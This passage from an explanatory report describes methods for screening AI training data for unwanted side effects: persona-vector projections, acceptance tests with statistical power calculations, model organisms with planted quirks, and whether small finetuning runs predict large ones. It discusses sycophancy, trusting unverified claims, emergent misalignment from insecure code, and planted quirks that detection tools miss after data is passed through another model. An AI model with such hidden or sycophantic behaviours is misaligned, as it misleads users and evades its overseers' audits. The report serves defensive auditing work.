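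Every example in these datasets carried the bias, and the researchers left mixed datasets for later work. If only 2% of the dosage records showed trust in unverified nurses, correct records would make up 98% of the average, and the signal might disappear. The method is still fast enough to be a useful first screen. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for finetuning.

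### Projecting data onto a persona vector

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed another way to screen data, using persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. To find one, a developer collects responses that show the trait and responses that don't, averages the model's activity over each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

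The developer then measures how far each training response lies in that direction, compared with the model's own answer to the same prompt. If r is the average activity for the training response, b is the average for the model's own answer, and v is the persona vector scaled to length 1, then:

projection difference = (r − b) · v

A positive average over the dataset suggests that training will strengthen the trait. For the dosage clause, a developer might build a vector for "trusts unverified claims" and look for records with a large positive difference.

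Generating the model's own answer to every prompt is slow. *DataShield* (2026) therefore replaces b with the activity at the last token of the prompt, and uses the result to filter out data that makes models comply with unsafe requests. Across three models, the projection correlated with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant each dataset was. This supports the shortcut, but doesn't establish that the projection finds faults that reading the text would miss, or that it predicts how much a model will change.

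The vector must also keep its meaning during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that this is possible, since vectors taken from early in a model's pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. The bigger limitation is that someone has to choose the trait, and a developer who screened Dolci for sycophancy and dishonesty would probably not have thought to build a vector for fan fiction about fish.

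### An acceptance test

In software, an acceptance test decides whether a finished product is good enough to use. The equivalent for behavioral data is to train on it and compare the result with a baseline. No standard procedure appears to exist, so this version for the dosage clause is a construction by analogy:

1. Before training, write down the largest acceptable violation rate for each case, and the largest acceptable change in other behaviors.
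2. Train a test model on the new dataset together with the data that will accompany it in the final run.
3. Train a baseline the same way, but replace the new dataset with ordinary data of the same size and format.
4. Repeat both with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the records.
5. Test all the models on the four dosage cases and on situations unlike the training data.

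The New York result shows why the baseline needs finetuning too. As in mutation testing, both models need to be trained several times because training is random. When Ye and colleagues trained on the same dataset again, some of the side effects they had found disappeared.

The test situations should differ from the records in more than wording. For the dosage clause, a developer could put the nurse's question late in a long conversation, ask it in Spanish, or give the assistant access to a patient's file. The developer could also test a different clause with the same structure, such as one that gives lawyers extra detail only when the operator vouches for them. This could help show whether the model has learned to distrust all users or to believe anyone with a professional title.

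Prediction is most useful for choosing which side effects to test for, since nobody can test for all of them. For example, a forecast that physics prompts will produce flattery gives the developer a specific evaluation to run. If the forecast is wrong, the developer has only asked the model a few hundred unnecessary questions.

### How many trials and training runs

Suppose the baseline breaks the dosage clause in 2% of trials with unverified nurses, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 4%. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the number of trials for each model is:

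n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the false alarm rate and the power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

With only 300 trials per model, the power would be about 30%, so the test would usually miss the doubling. All 1,140 trials also have to involve unverified nurses.

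This calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. The judge described earlier, which catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of good answers, would flag 6.5% of the baseline's answers and 8.0% of the test model's. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 4,700 trials per model.

A large number of trials on one trained model still gives information only about that model. Suppose that the true violation rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The table shows how clearly the test would then distinguish 2% from 4%, with a perfect judge:

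| Training runs for each dataset | Trials per run | Standard error of the difference | The 2-point difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140 | 1.6 points | 1.3 |
| 5 | 228 | 0.95 points | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1,140 | 0.71 points | 2.8 |

The design in the last row has roughly 80% power, or slightly less because the developer has to estimate the variation between runs. Spreading the same 1,140 trials over five runs helps much more than asking one model additional questions, but it requires finetuning ten models in total.

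A result that isn't statistically significant should not count as a pass. If one baseline model and one test model have violation rates of 2.0% and 2.5% in 1,140 trials each, the 95% confidence interval for the change extends from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 1.7 points. Accounting for variation between runs would widen it. A developer who will accept a rise of at most one point needs more evidence before using the data.

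### The same behavior from different training methods

An acceptance test might also use tools that inspect a model's internal activity, which could reveal behaviors that no test question triggers. Researchers usually validate these tools on models with planted behaviors, called model organisms, such as those in AuditBench. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the tools' success depends heavily on how the model organism was trained.

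Researchers taught small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they used seven training methods, including demonstrations, documents and preference pairs. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed the quirk about equally often, then tried to identify the quirk with four tools.

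Results varied widely between versions with the same quirk, and the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another. The most realistic method built the quirk into the model's original preference data instead of adding a separate finetuning stage at the end. With two of the tools, this version was always the hardest or nearly the hardest to identify.

How the researchers produced the data also mattered. When they replaced the submarine data with newly generated synthetic data, the models mentioned submarines just as often, but the quirk was generally harder to detect with the tools. The order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain these results.

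In another experiment, closer to a synthetic data pipeline, Szablewski and colleagues had the quirky models write demonstrations, then trained models from a different family on those demonstrations. One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the models trained on their output, even though the quirk was about equally strong in both.

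A quick trial that finetunes a finished model on the dosage data alone could therefore make these tools look more reliable than they are. They might easily detect a tendency to trust nurses in the trial model but miss it in the final one, where the same records are part of a much larger mixture. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were benign, so the sizes of these gaps may differ for larger models or harmful quirks. Testers still need to ask the final model the nurse's question, whatever the tools' results.

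### Whether small runs predict large ones

Training a frontier model ten times to test one dataset is impractical, so a developer will want to use a smaller model or a shorter run. Ye and colleagues provide some support for using a smaller model. They found all their side effects with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then trained five other models on the same data. They found that 82% of the datasets also had a significant effect on a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 72% affected all five models.

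Only 53% of datasets affected every model when all three LLM readers failed to predict the side effect, compared with 84% when the readers predicted it. Small runs therefore seem least dependable for the faults that are hardest to find by reading. The percentages count any significant rise, so they don't show whether the effect was equally large in each model.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, studied the size of such effects. They finetuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured the same behavior on other subjects. The two rates followed roughly the same line for all five models, after a transformation based on the normal distribution:

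Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. The line's intercept is α and its slope is β. In an invented example with α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions would give unsafe answers to about 31% of home repair questions.

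To test whether the line applies to a new model, the researchers fitted it to four models and predicted the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. When trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested on medical questions, one OLMo model had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. In the invented example, that slope would lower the prediction from 31% to 20%.

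These results also suggest that a shorter training run may still show how far a behavior will spread, because changing the length of training or the learning rate mostly moved a model along the same line. But training only some of the model's layers changed the slope for unsafe answers, so a trial that updates only the last few layers could make a dataset look safer than it is.

The evidence is mixed on whether low-rank adaptation, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights to save memory, has the same effects as full finetuning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the two gave nearly the same slopes in a 14-billion-parameter model. But Nadaf describes another study of insecure code, with a 32-billion-parameter model, in which low-rank training activated the persona linked to misalignment and full finetuning on identical data did not. A trial should therefore use the same method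 as the final run where possible.

A fault that appears in a small run is a good reason to examine the data before spending more. A clean result is weaker evidence, especially since training on insecure code made only the largest models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study reliably misaligned. Developers who train models regularly can measure how reliable their small trials are by running the same tests on each trial and on the final model, then counting how often the trial correctly predicted the final model's faults.
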